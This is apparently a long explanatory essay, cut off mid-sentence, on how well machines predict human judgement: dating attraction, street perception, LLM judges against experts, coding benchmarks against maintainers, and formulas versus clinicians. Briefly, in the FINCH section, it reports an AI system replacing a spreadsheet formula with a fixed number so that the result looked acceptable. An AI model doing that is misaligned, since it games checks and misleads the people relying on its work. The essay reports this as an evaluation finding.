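Language models have learned a lot about how people behave from text, so they might extract more information from the same questionnaires. In *Love First, Know Later*, Shang, Yan and Liu (2025) used a language model to simulate dates from records of speed-dating events at Columbia University. They turned each participant's answers into a character, and the model played both characters in a conversation. A second prompt then produced ratings of how the date had gone from each person's perspective and from an outside perspective. A simple formula combined the ratings to predict whether the two real people had both said yes.

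One way to score such predictions is by how often a randomly chosen real match gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-match, where 0.5 is chance. The simulated dates reached 0.60, and logistic regression, a standard formula that weights each answer, reached 0.61. On another common measure, which balances false matches against missed ones, the simulation reached 0.67 and logistic regression 0.66. The two methods are level on these figures, although Shang and colleagues describe theirs as better than the simpler ones.

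Even a clear win would have left the main question open. Two popular people will often both say yes, so a machine can predict some matches from general appeal alone. And a simulated date can contain only what the questionnaires and the model's general knowledge already imply, so it would miss an attraction that came from someone's laugh. Shang and colleagues concede that text misses non-verbal cues, but hope that written descriptions of gesture and tone will help.

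Other work with language models concerns general appeal from the start. In the first experiment of *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026), models rate 12 invented students, whose profiles the researchers wrote to be attractive, mixed or unattractive. The scores do not reflect any particular person's preferences.

A different approach is to measure the person while she is deciding. PsyPost's *Researchers predict romantic attraction using brain signals and AI* reports an experiment in a dating-app setting in which a model used electrical signals from participants' brains to predict whether they found someone attractive. It was right 71.3% of the time, and more often for participants who liked few people. Unless the researchers corrected for it, that higher accuracy may come partly from how rarely those participants liked anyone, since a model that always predicts no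 is right 90% of the time about someone who likes one person in ten. The method does predict an individual's preference, but the signals exist only once she is looking at the profile, and by then it would be just as easy to ask her.

Past choices seem more promising. Suppose a fourth woman dates A, B and C and, like the first rater, likes B more and A less than their general appeal would suggest. If she then meets a fourth man, D, and likes him more than expected, a machine could recommend D to the first rater without any information about personality. Shops and film services make recommendations this way. A dating app has the necessary records, but the forests in the 2017 study were given only the questionnaires, not whom a student had liked earlier in the evening. It is unknown whether the method would find any pattern in four-minute dates. It would find little if most of the pair-specific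 part comes from what happens during the conversation.

### Which of these streets looks safer?

Place Pulse 2.0 collected more than a million comparisons of street photographs online. A visitor saw two photographs from Google Street View and a question, such as which place looked safer, and chose the left one, the right one or "equal". The other questions were which place looked livelier, more beautiful, wealthier, more depressing or more boring.

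Researchers have trained models on these choices in two main ways. One is to turn the comparisons into a score for each photograph, using a method such as the Bradley–Terry model, and then train a model to predict the score from the image. The other is to train a twin network directly on the choices. The network processes both photographs with the same weights and predicts which one the visitor chose. Training adjusts the weights slightly whenever the prediction is wrong, and after many thousands of pairs the network has learned which visual features make a photograph more likely to be chosen.

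Neither kind of model receives any information about the visitor, so both merge people whose tastes differ, as the Bradley–Terry model does.

A newer option is a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images. It doesn't need to be trained on street comparisons first. In *UrbanAlign*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) began by simply asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which of two streets looked wealthier, safer and so on. It agreed with the majority of human voters 56.7% of the time, averaged over the six qualities, compared with 50% for random guessing.

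They then tried to get more out of GPT-4o without retraining it:

1. They showed it streets that people had rated high and low, and asked it to name between five and ten visible features that might explain the difference. For wealth, it named features such as the condition of façades and paving.
2. For each new pair of streets, one prompt described what was visible, a second argued both sides, and a third scored both streets from 1 to 10 on every feature.
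3. They calibrated the scores against human ratings. For each new pair, a program found the most similar pairs that people had already judged, and worked out which features had mattered there.

The third step accounts for interactions between features that a simple points formula cannot capture. For example, well-kept greenery was a strong sign of wealth in suburban scenes, but the condition of the infrastructure mattered more in dense city centres.

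Accuracy rose to 72.2% after calibration. To compare this with human performance, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly split the people who had judged the same pair into two random groups and checked whether the groups' majority choices matched.

| Quality | GPT-4o asked directly | After calibration | Agreement between two groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 61.9% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| Wealthy | 60.2% | 74.0% | 85.7% |
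| Boring | 48.7% | 70.2% | 85.5% |
| Beautiful | 62.9% | 69.8% | 82.9% |
| Lively | 49.4% | 69.4% | 78.4% |
| Depressing | 57.3% | 68.2% | 86.7% |

The machine matches the human figure for safety and falls 9 to 18 points short for the other qualities. This is encouraging for a method that needs only a few hundred human comparisons per quality, but the result is less certain than it looks in the table.

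First, most of the improvement depends on tuning. With one default setting for all six qualities, accuracy was 58.4%, barely better than asking GPT-4o directly. It reached 72.2% only after a search of 50,000 combinations of settings for the best one for each quality. Zhang and colleagues say that the search used separate pairs from the final test. But all six winning combinations include a filter that keeps 60% of pairs, selected by confidence, and the final accuracies rest on only 43 to 50 pairs per quality. The 81.6% for safety, for example, is 40 right answers out of 49. Judging by these counts, the filter seems to have removed the hardest test pairs. If so, the calibrated method was tested on easier pairs than GPT-4o was when asked directly.

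The margins of error are wide because there are so few pairs. The 95% interval for safety runs from about 69% to 92%, so the match with the human figure could easily be luck. The intervals for beautiful, lively and depressing streets extend below 56.7%, contrary to the paper's claim that none of them does.

The human figures are not an upper limit for the machine either. Most pairs of photographs in Place Pulse had a single vote, and many of the rest had only two, which made each "group" one person. The machine had the easier task of predicting the majority of all the votes, and only for pairs with a clear majority. When two people had judged a pair and disagreed, Zhang and colleagues left it out of the machine's test but counted it in the human comparison. Only 4,819 of about 1.2 million pairs had at least two votes and a clear winner.

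### What people and machines agree on in Montreal

*Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025) uses much more detailed questions than which of two streets looks safer. Twelve people from seven community organisations in Montreal described 100 street scenes, half photographs and half realistic computer-generated images. They filled in a form with 30 categories, from the layout of the space and the amount of vegetation to the overall impression. Seven vision-language models then filled in the same form.

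For questions with one answer, the score was the share of scenes where the model chose the majority's answer. For questions that allowed several answers, it was the number of labels that both the people and the model chose, divided by the number that either chose. If people called a square "comfortable" and "accessible" and the model called it "comfortable" and "lively", they shared one label out of three, for a score of 0.33.

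The best model, a version of Claude Sonnet, averaged 0.31 across the 30 categories, and the weakest averaged 0.16. These scores are not comparable with the 56.7% from *UrbanAlign*, because a model guessing between two streets will be right half the time, more often than one guessing from a long list of labels. The models did best on features that anyone can point to, such as the layout of the space and the presence of people and vegetation, averaging roughly 0.4 to 0.5. They scored close to zero on sustainability, public amenities and cultural elements, and did poorly on overall impression.

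The human participants, too, agreed most about visible things, especially the presence of people, seating and economic activity. In general, the models did better where the participants agreed more. Part of this is inevitable, because noise in the human judgements limits any model's score, and each scene had only one to three human descriptions.

Disagreement among people does not fully explain the models' scores. People agreed well about economic activity, but the models' scores there were only middling. The models scored well on the layout of the space, even though people often hesitated over whether to call a space open or partly enclosed.

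For overall impression, people most often chose "accessible" and "comfortable", whereas several models kept answering "not applicable". The instructions partly explain this difference. In *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*, Mushkani (2026) explains that the models had to use "not applicable" when they were unsure, while people could choose "cannot judge" instead. He argues that researchers should always publish how much people agreed, and how often they declined to answer, next to a model's score. Without those figures, a reader cannot tell whether a model scored poorly because it misread the streets or because the question has no settled answer.

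Mushkani also wants the people affected by the resulting decisions to have a say in the categories and the scoring. If a council used such scores to choose which streets to repair, someone would already have decided what "comfortable" meant and whose opinion counted.

### Whose average?

Even an accurate prediction of the average preference depends on whose judgements were averaged. Zhang and colleagues cite two 2025 studies on this point. Jin and Cai found that models trained on Place Pulse transferred poorly to Chinese cities, and Quintana and colleagues found that people's judgements of streets vary with their demographic background and personality.

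A model could fail some people even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 80% of the voters come from places where a crowded street at night suggests safety, and 20% from places where it suggests pickpockets. The majority will pick the crowded street as the safer of a pair almost every time. A model trained on the votes will learn to do the same, so it will predict the majority's choices very well and get the minority's wrong on nearly every such pair. More votes from the same mix of people would make the model more confident without making it more useful to the minority.

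Local calibration is the obvious remedy, and it takes fairly little work with methods like *UrbanAlign*, which need few human comparisons. But a model calibrated to the majority's preferences in Montreal will still predict those preferences, not the preferences of residents who disagree.

### Average appeal and one person's preference

On a simple reading, this evidence suggests that machines can predict what people like on average but not what one person will like.

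The speed-dating results support this well. The same random forests, using the same questionnaires, predicted some of people's popularity but none of the attraction specific to a pair. Both measures had a reliability above 0.8, so noise does not explain the difference.

The dates also allow a rough estimate of how much use general appeal is to one person who is choosing between two others. If predictions and true preferences both follow bell curves and correlate at r, then

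P(the prediction picks the one she prefers) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A rater's general tendency to rate people high or low doesn't affect which of two dates she prefers. Her choice depends only on each date's general appeal and her specific liking for each, and general appeal accounts for roughly 42% of their combined variance. A matchmaker who knew everyone's general appeal exactly would therefore make predictions that correlate with one person's preferences at about √0.42, or 0.65, and would pick the date she prefers 72% of the time. The questionnaires predicted only about a fifth of the variance in general appeal, which lowers the correlation to 0.3 and the success rate to 60%.

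The street studies seem to fit the other half of the pattern, but they did not test it. *UrbanAlign* was scored against majority votes, after most of the disputed pairs had been removed, and nobody compared its choices with a single person's. For the Huddersfield safety ratings, we estimate that a perfect prediction of the average rating would correlate with one person's ratings at about 0.37. By the same formula, it would pick the street that person rates as safer about 62% of the time. This low figure reflects both the person's lasting taste and the noise in a single rating, and separating the two would require people to rate the same photographs twice.

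Some results fit this reading poorly. Of the six Place Pulse qualities, people agreed most about which streets looked depressing, but the calibrated machine did worst on that quality. The gap was nearly the same for boring streets. The machine missed much of what people agreed on in both cases, so the average judgement can be hard to predict too. Perhaps how depressing or boring a street looks depends on the whole scene rather than on features that a model can list and score.

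One person's preference can also be predicted in principle. Impressions reported after a date predicted part of it, and brain signals apparently did too. Both became available only once the person had met or seen the candidate, and it is not yet known whether her earlier choices could predict her preference sooner. A study of streets could test that fairly cheaply. Each participant would judge several hundred pairs, some of them twice, and the researchers would train one model on everybody's choices and another that also used the participant's own. If a participant judged the repeated pairs consistently, but the second model predicted her remaining choices no better than the first, that would support the simple reading.

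## How far do automatic scores of written work and code depart from expert judgement?

The studies of dates and streets compared machines with people's preferences. Reports and code, by contrast, have to meet an unwritten professional standard. Judged by that standard, automatic scores can be too high or too low overall, rank work in the wrong order, or misjudge a single case.

Suppose a consultancy wants a machine to mark reports by three analysts, Ana, Ben and Cleo. The partners would give their reports average marks of 8, 7 and 6 out of ten, respectively.

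- If the machine gives them 9, 8 and 7, the level is wrong. The firm can still see who writes best, but it will send out reports that the partners would have held back.
- If it gives them 7, 8 and 6, the order is wrong, and Ben gets Ana's promotion.
- If it passes one of Cleo's bad reports, the verdict on a single case is wrong. This can happen often without affecting the averages, as long as the machine also fails about as many good reports.

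A machine may therefore rank the analysts well after a hundred reports and still score any single report unreliably. If its scores are too high or too low on average, the partners can estimate and correct the error by marking a random sample themselves.

### 4,000 hours of marking

In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) collected an unusually large set of expert judgements. They recruited 47 people with business experience in Europe, who wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on. In one question, the head of a German grocery chain wants a one-page memo on whether to expand into Italy. Six language models answered every question, and two experts judged each answer without knowing which model had written it.

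The experts marked each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as its reasoning and how realistic its plans were. They also checked it against a list of 5 to 10 points that the question's author thought a good answer should cover, and ranked the six answers by preference. Each question took one expert about five hours, and the whole exercise took more than 4,000 hours.

Even so, the experts often disagreed. One gave a memo about the grocery chain an average mark of 4.2 and the other gave it 1.8. They were much closer on the checklist, where they gave the memo 2 and 1.5 points out of 8. Across the study, two experts' marks correlated at only 0.29, compared with 0.52 for their checklist scores. Writing down part of the standard as separate questions made the judgements more alike, but experts using a checklist can't give credit for anything its author forgot to include.

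Experts also wrote answers to 33 questions. The graders found 92% of these answers adequate, compared with 39% of the best model's answers to the same questions. The gap probably exaggerates the models' weakness, because the experts who wrote the answers had also written the checklists and had earlier reworked each question, about 30 times on average, until a language model missed enough of the points. *EuroExec* is better evidence about automatic scores, because it applied all of them to the same answers.

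### Counting shared words

Arnal and colleagues calculated two word-overlap scores, BLEU and ROUGE, for 32 of the questions that had an expert's answer. BLEU correlated with the experts' marks at 0.27 and ROUGE at 0.37. These correlations are low partly because the experts' marks are noisy. If two experts' marks correlate at 0.29, even a perfect automatic score could correlate with their average at only about 0.67, so ROUGE reached a little over half of the maximum.

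The formulas also got the order of the systems wrong. BLEU put Claude Opus 4.8 first, although the experts placed it third. ROUGE gave the same score, 0.41, to three systems whose average expert marks ranged from 3.30 to 3.78.

Word-overlap formulas treat "Approve the joint venture" and "Reject the joint venture" as similar because they share three words out of four, while two excellent memos may share very few. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that such formulas assume a target that somebody can formalise. A translation comes fairly close to having such a target, but a recommendation to a supervisory board doesn't.

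### A judge that stretches the scale

Arnal and colleagues then had a language-model judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, fill in the same forms as the experts.

| System | Experts' mark | Judge's mark | Experts' checklist score | Judge's checklist score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
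| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The judge ranked the six systems in the same order as the experts and gave the same average mark, 3.65, but it marked the best systems too high and the worst too low. A gap of 0.3 between two systems in the experts' marks became about 0.5 in the judge's.

Someone choosing the best of the six would make the same choice with either set of marks. But a company that required an average mark of at least 3 would accept Mistral Large on the experts' marks and reject it on the judge's.

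The judge's marks differ from the experts' in a regular way that can be corrected. Dividing each mark's distance from 3.65 by 1.66 brings all six to within about 0.11 of the experts' marks, though this correction was fitted to only those six marks and might not hold for a seventh system. It would not work for the checklist, where the judge was stricter than the experts with every system, by 1 to 11 percentage points. How much too high or too low the scores are depends on what the judge has to fill in, as well as on which judge is used.

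### Why the judge agrees with experts more than they agree with each other

Six answers to a question form 15 pairs. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two graders order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways. Graders who agree on 10 pairs and disagree on 5 have a tau of 0.33. Two experts ranking the same answers had an average tau of 0.34. The automatic judge and one expert had a tau of 0.47, which means they agreed on about one more pair than the two experts did.

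Arnal and colleagues call it "wrong-headed" to conclude that the judge represents the average human better than a single expert does. They regard its higher agreement as an artefact of its wider spread of scores. But stretching scores doesn't change their order. If a grader gives three answers 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8, doubling the gaps leaves the ranking, and therefore tau, unchanged. A wider spread could affect tau only by reducing the number of ties. The judge's advantage was also just as large when everyone ranked the answers directly instead of scoring them.

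A simpler explanation, based on the formula for disagreement among judges, is that the judge predicts the experts' consensus fairly consistently, while each expert's scores include some individual noise. The last column of this table applies the formula to agreement between two experts, assuming that scores are normally distributed.

| Basis of the ranking | Two experts | Judge and one expert | Perfect predictor of the consensus and one expert |
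|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Marks | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Checklist | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

The judge falls between a second expert and a perfect predictor in every row. The formula also predicts that the judge's tau with the average of the two experts will be between 0.56 and 0.59, and the measured values were 0.54 and 0.55. So the artefact explanation looks wrong.

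Still, the judge's result is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a judge ranked the six systems in the same order every time, from Fable 5 first and GPT-5.5 second down to Mistral Large, without reading the answers. Based on the average ranks that the experts gave the systems, this judge would have a tau of about 0.40 with one expert. It too would agree with the experts more than they agree with each other. Arnal and colleagues' broader complaint, that the judge misses the subtlety of expert evaluation, could therefore be right even if their explanation of the numbers is wrong.

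*Beyond correlation* (2024) shows that when data is full of disagreements, even random labels can seem to agree with people better than people agree with each other. If two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, a coin toss is certain to match one of them. The paper therefore separates the cases by how much people agree before comparing people with the machine. When people were close to unanimous, they agreed with one another far more than the machine agreed with them.

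Averaging the experts' scores also favours the automatic judge. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) found that a judge correlated with the mean of 16 experts more closely than the experts correlated with each other, but because of the averaging, a judge of quite ordinary quality could have done the same.

Noise in human ratings does not always explain why an automatic judge falls short. Nine people rated 300 responses for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), and their ratings correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. A perfect judge's scores could have correlated at about 0.98 with any one person's ratings, so a substantially lower correlation would be due to the judge's own errors.

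### How close is "close to human agreement"?

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI systems' work with professionals' work on tasks from 44 occupations. An expert in the occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, such as slide decks or spreadsheets. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, also built a cheaper automatic grader based on GPT-5.

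The grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. If only one of the two declared a tie, that counted as half an agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as only 5 points below human agreement but, as with essays, a grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. If experts split 82 to 18 on every comparison, two of them would agree about 70% of the time, but a grader that always gave the majority's answer would agree with an expert 82% of the time. If experts were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, the limit would be 71%. The grader was therefore between 5 and 16 points below the highest possible agreement, depending on how the experts' disagreements were spread across the comparisons.

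Agreement also depends on how easy the cases are. Experts preferred the work of GPT-4o, the weakest system whose results the paper gives in detail, in only 12.5% of its comparisons with human work, so a grader could have agreed with them on most of these comparisons by always choosing the human's work. Both kinds of agreement were highest for the weaker systems.

The choice of reference can matter even more. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In one study, a judge's verdict matched at least one expert 83% of the time but matched the majority only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert is a very forgiving test, because it gets easier the more the experts disagree.

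### Position, length and self-preference

Zheng and colleagues suggest putting the answers in random order to counter a judge's bias towards the first answer. This does not correct a preference for long answers or for a particular model's style, because an answer's length and style are the same in any position.

*EuroExec* allows a rough check of whether the judge rewards length. The experts' marks barely depended on how long an answer was (the correlation was 0.09), so a judge that rewarded length would have departed from them. GPT-5.5 wrote by far the longest answers, and the judge's average mark for it was 0.20 above the experts'. The general stretching of the scale already predicts a difference of 0.17, which leaves almost nothing for length to explain. On the checklist, the judge was 7 points stricter with GPT-5.5 than the experts were. One judge's treatment of one system is weak evidence,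 and other judges may well behave differently.

*GDPval* shows signs of self-preference. Its automatic grader, an OpenAI model, agreed less with experts when it assessed work by capable OpenAI models. Some fall in agreement was likely because good work is harder to tell apart from a professional's, but the grader came closer to the level of human agreement on other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. Lower agreement alone doesn't show that the grader was too generous, because a grader that was too harsh would also agree less with experts. Arnal and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of the problem by choosing a judge from a company whose models they were not testing.

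Different judges also have different biases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge whose settings allowed random variation agreed with its own earlier verdicts 86% of the time, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. The paper concludes that the choice of judge may harm a benchmark more than randomness within one judge.

### Wrong verdicts that cancel out

An automatic judge can get the overall pass rate nearly right and still misjudge many individual results. *FINCH* (2025) tested AI systems on 172 finance and accounting jobs, many based on the spreadsheets and emails of the energy company Enron. Both people and a language-model judge decided whether each result was acceptable, and the model could compare the result with a reference solution.

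For Claude Sonnet 4.5, people passed 43 jobs and the judge passed 50, so the judge's pass rate was only 4 percentage points too high. The gap was small because most of the judge's errors cancelled out in the total. It passed 12 jobs that people had failed, about a quarter of all the jobs it passed, and failed 5 that people had passed.

The judge's verdicts matched people's on 90% of those jobs, but a judge that failed every job would have matched on 75%. For the stronger system, GPT 5.1 Pro, agreement was 82%. Sometimes the judge was right when the verdicts differed, because it had detected that a system had replaced a formula with a fixed number, which is hard for a person to spot on screen.

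A judge can also make a mistake because it lacks information it needs. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a system that was asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It replied that it could not tell from its source passages. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

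Kumar and colleagues measured the effect on a larger set of claims. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items that a judge flags and the share of sound items that it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but the worst judge with the source beat the best one without it. Most of their theory's detailed numerical predictions failed, but all three judges did better with the source.

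Giving a judge more information can lower its precision, the share of its complaints that are justified. In news summarisation, where many different summaries are acceptable, adding a correct reference summary to the source article removed 82% of the gain in precision that the article had provided. The judge may treat differences from the reference as errors, as BLEU and ROUGE do.

Some newer judges collect evidence by opening files, running code or looking up facts. You et al. compared five of them on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. These judges can find only what somebody has recorded. For example, a partner may know that a client's last consultant was sacked for recommending the same merger, but a judge can't learn this from the project folder if nobody wrote it down. *GDPval* excludes tasks that depend heavily on such tacit knowledge, so its agreement figures come from work that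 suits an automatic grader relatively well.

### Code that passes its tests

Because a computer can run code, it seems easier to judge automatically than a memo. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. An AI system proposes a change to the code, and the benchmark runs tests to see whether the change solves the problem without breaking anything else.

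In a real project, a change also has to satisfy a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code. In March 2026 the research organisation METR published a study in which four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI systems, without being told who or what had written them. Most of the changes had passed the tests, and METR counted those that failed as rejections.

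The published counts imply that about 56% of the systems' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 21%. But maintainers are inconsistent too, and accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written changes METR gave them, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier. To allow for this, METR divided the AI systems' acceptance rates by 0.68, which raises the 21% to a little over 30%. The average gap between tests and maintainers then falls from 35 percentage points to 24, with a standard error of 2.7.

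The adjustment is reasonable but rough. It assumes that every rejection of a human-written change was a mistake and that maintainers make such mistakes equally often with AI-written code. It does not account for bad changes that maintainers accepted by mistake.

Maintainers rejected some changes because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that many were rejected for basic errors, such as breaking other code or failing to fix the problem. Even when METR counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the systems scored only about half as high as they had on the tests.

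A model with a higher test score did not always produce more code that maintainers would accept. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on 60 of the study's 95 problems, compared with 51 for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes. Much of the improvement was code that now worked but was still too poorly written to accept. METR found weak evidence that test scores were generally rising faster than acceptance, but the trend went the other way in one of the three projects.

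The study does not show that AI systems are unable to satisfy maintainers. The systems had one attempt, whereas human developers usually get comments and try again, and METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. The reviews were also somewhat artificial, because the tasks were old and the maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. The 24-point gap was measured on five models, so subtracting it from a current system's score would not give a reliable estimate.

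### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also be too strict. METR asked maintainers to review some changes that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected change for only 1 of 27 problems. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly a fifth.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, found many more faults in a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had previously recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Software flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and five experienced engineers reviewed each one separately. The agents' review classed 200 tasks as broken (27% of the total), and the engineers' review classed 249 (34%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's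 tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. A hidden test might, for example, reject a program that reported the right error in different words. Some task descriptions left out whole requirements or were misleading. These faults make good systems look worse than they are, so OpenAI, which sells such systems, has an interest in finding them. But the audit also found tests that checked too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

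The best system reported on the benchmark scored 80.3%, so it failed fewer than 20% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests could account for some of those passes. In other cases, the system must have produced a detail that the task description did not ask for, perhaps by guessing correctly or because it had seen the project's code during training. It is therefore hard to tell what a pass on a broken task shows, or whether the overall score is too high or too low.

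Many of these faults arise because developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers about how it should work. The participants already knew what they had agreed, so they didn't need to put it all in the problem description. An AI system that gets only the description still has to meet a standard partly settled in that discussion.

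## When is a formula more accurate than the person it replaces?

Comparisons between a machine and an expert usually count every disagreement as the machine's error, but a later outcome may show that the expert was wrong. Psychologists have used such outcomes to compare formulas with experts since the 1940s, and in most of these comparisons simple formulas have done at least as well as the experts.

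### Meehl's question

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked how best to combine information already collected. Suppose a parole board knows a prisoner's age, his past offences and an interviewer's rating of him, and wants to predict whether he will offend again. The board can discuss the file and form an impression, or it can put the same facts into a formula fitted to past cases. Meehl called these the clinical and statistical methods. He reviewed about 20 studies and concluded that formulas generally predicted better.

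A person may still have to collect the facts that a formula uses, so this question is narrower than whether machines judge better than people. For example, with the score that Virginia Apgar published for newborn babies in 1953, a doctor or midwife gives the baby 0, 1 or 2 for each of heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and colour, and the formula only adds up the five numbers.

In 1996 Grove and Meehl compared 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and concluded that the formula almost always equalled or beat the person. In 2000 Grove and other colleagues published a fuller statistical analysis, also of 136 studies, which found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis,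 and people were substantially more accurate in 6–16%. The rest showed little difference. Grove and Meehl found nothing in common among the few studies favouring people, and suspected that those results came from a mixture of luck and information that the clinicians had but the formula lacked.

Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), asked the same question about choosing employees and students, using 25 samples from 17 studies. To avoid favouring the formula, they allowed it no information that the person lacked. When a formula had been tested on the same people it was fitted to, they also estimated how much accuracy it would lose on new people.

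For job performance, the experts' overall judgements correlated with the outcome at 0.28 and the formulas at 0.44. Kuncel and colleagues call this an improvement of more than 50%, which is true of the correlations, but the gain is smaller for an employer choosing between two applicants. If predictions and performance follow bell curves, the employer would pick the better applicant 59% of the time using the experts' judgements and 65% of the time using the formula. The formula would still be wrong in 35% of such choices, but the gain is worth having for a firm that hires hundreds of people, particularly as the formula costs almost nothing to run.

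The outcome here was often a supervisor's rating. So the formulas were partly better than recruiters at predicting what another person would think.

### A formula copied from the judge

A formula fitted to the outcomes of thousands of earlier cases has an obvious advantage over a human judge. More surprisingly, a formula fitted only to a judge's verdicts can also be more accurate than that judge.

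*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used data from 29 clinicians who had judged whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic from 11 scores on a personality test. For each clinician, Goldberg built a formula by finding the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced the clinician's verdicts. The clinicians' verdicts correlated with the true diagnoses at 0.28 on average, and the formulas' at 0.31. The gain is small, but the formulas were fitted only to the clinicians' verdicts, not to the true diagnoses. The formulas were generally still more accurate than the clinicians when Goldberg built them from a small set of cases and tested them on new ones.

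Dawes (1979), in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, compared this result with others and added some deliberately crude formulas. One gave every cue (a recorded fact that the judge could use) the same weight. Another used random weights, and Dawes chose only whether each cue counted for or against. The numbers are correlations with the outcome.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
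|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by the students' teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Random weights did about as well as the copies' weights, or better, so the copies' success did not depend on capturing the judges' knowledge of how much each cue matters. The judges mostly supplied whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction, and the copies applied this more consistently than the judges did.

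Equal weights can do this well because sensible cues tend to rise and fall together. If two cues correlate at 0.5, scores that weight them equally correlate at 0.98 with scores that give one cue double weight, so both formulas will rank applicants almost identically. The choice of cues matters far more, and somebody who knows the field has to make it.

### The lens-model equation

The lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, shows when a formula that copies a judge will be more accurate than the judge. It treats the cues as a lens through which the judge looks at an outcome she can't see directly. The Brunswik Society (2025) gives an example from 1955, in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to inkblots. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' IQ test scores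 was 0.47.

To split up a number like that, researchers fit two linear formulas to the same cues, one predicting the outcome and the other predicting the judge's verdict. Each formula leaves something unexplained. The judge's accuracy, which is the correlation between her verdicts and the outcomes, is then

accuracy = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

- R_e is the correlation between the outcome and the formula that predicts it. It is low if the outcome depends largely on luck or on things nobody recorded.
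- R_s is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the formula that predicts them. It is 1 if she always applies the same linear rule to the cues.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is 1 if her weights put the cases in line with the best weights.
- C is the correlation between the leftovers, the parts of the outcome and of her verdicts that the formulas miss. It is above zero if she tends to depart from her usual rule in the right direction.

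The two square roots are the sizes of the leftovers. The equation has one term for accuracy that comes from the recorded cues and one for accuracy that comes from something else. There are only two terms because the leftovers are, by construction, uncorrelated with the cues.

Suppose G is 0.9, R_e is 0.6 and R_s is 0.8. A judge who sees nothing of value beyond the recorded cues has C = 0, and her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.43. A copy of her applies her rule with perfect consistency, so R_s becomes 1 and accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. (A formula fitted to outcomes would have the best weights too, and would reach 0.6.)

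The copy also throws away her leftovers. With these numbers the second term is C × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48C. If C is 0.3, the judge gains 0.14 from it, reaches 0.58 and beats her copy. She draws level when 0.48C makes up the missing 0.108, which happens at C = 0.225. In general, the break-even is

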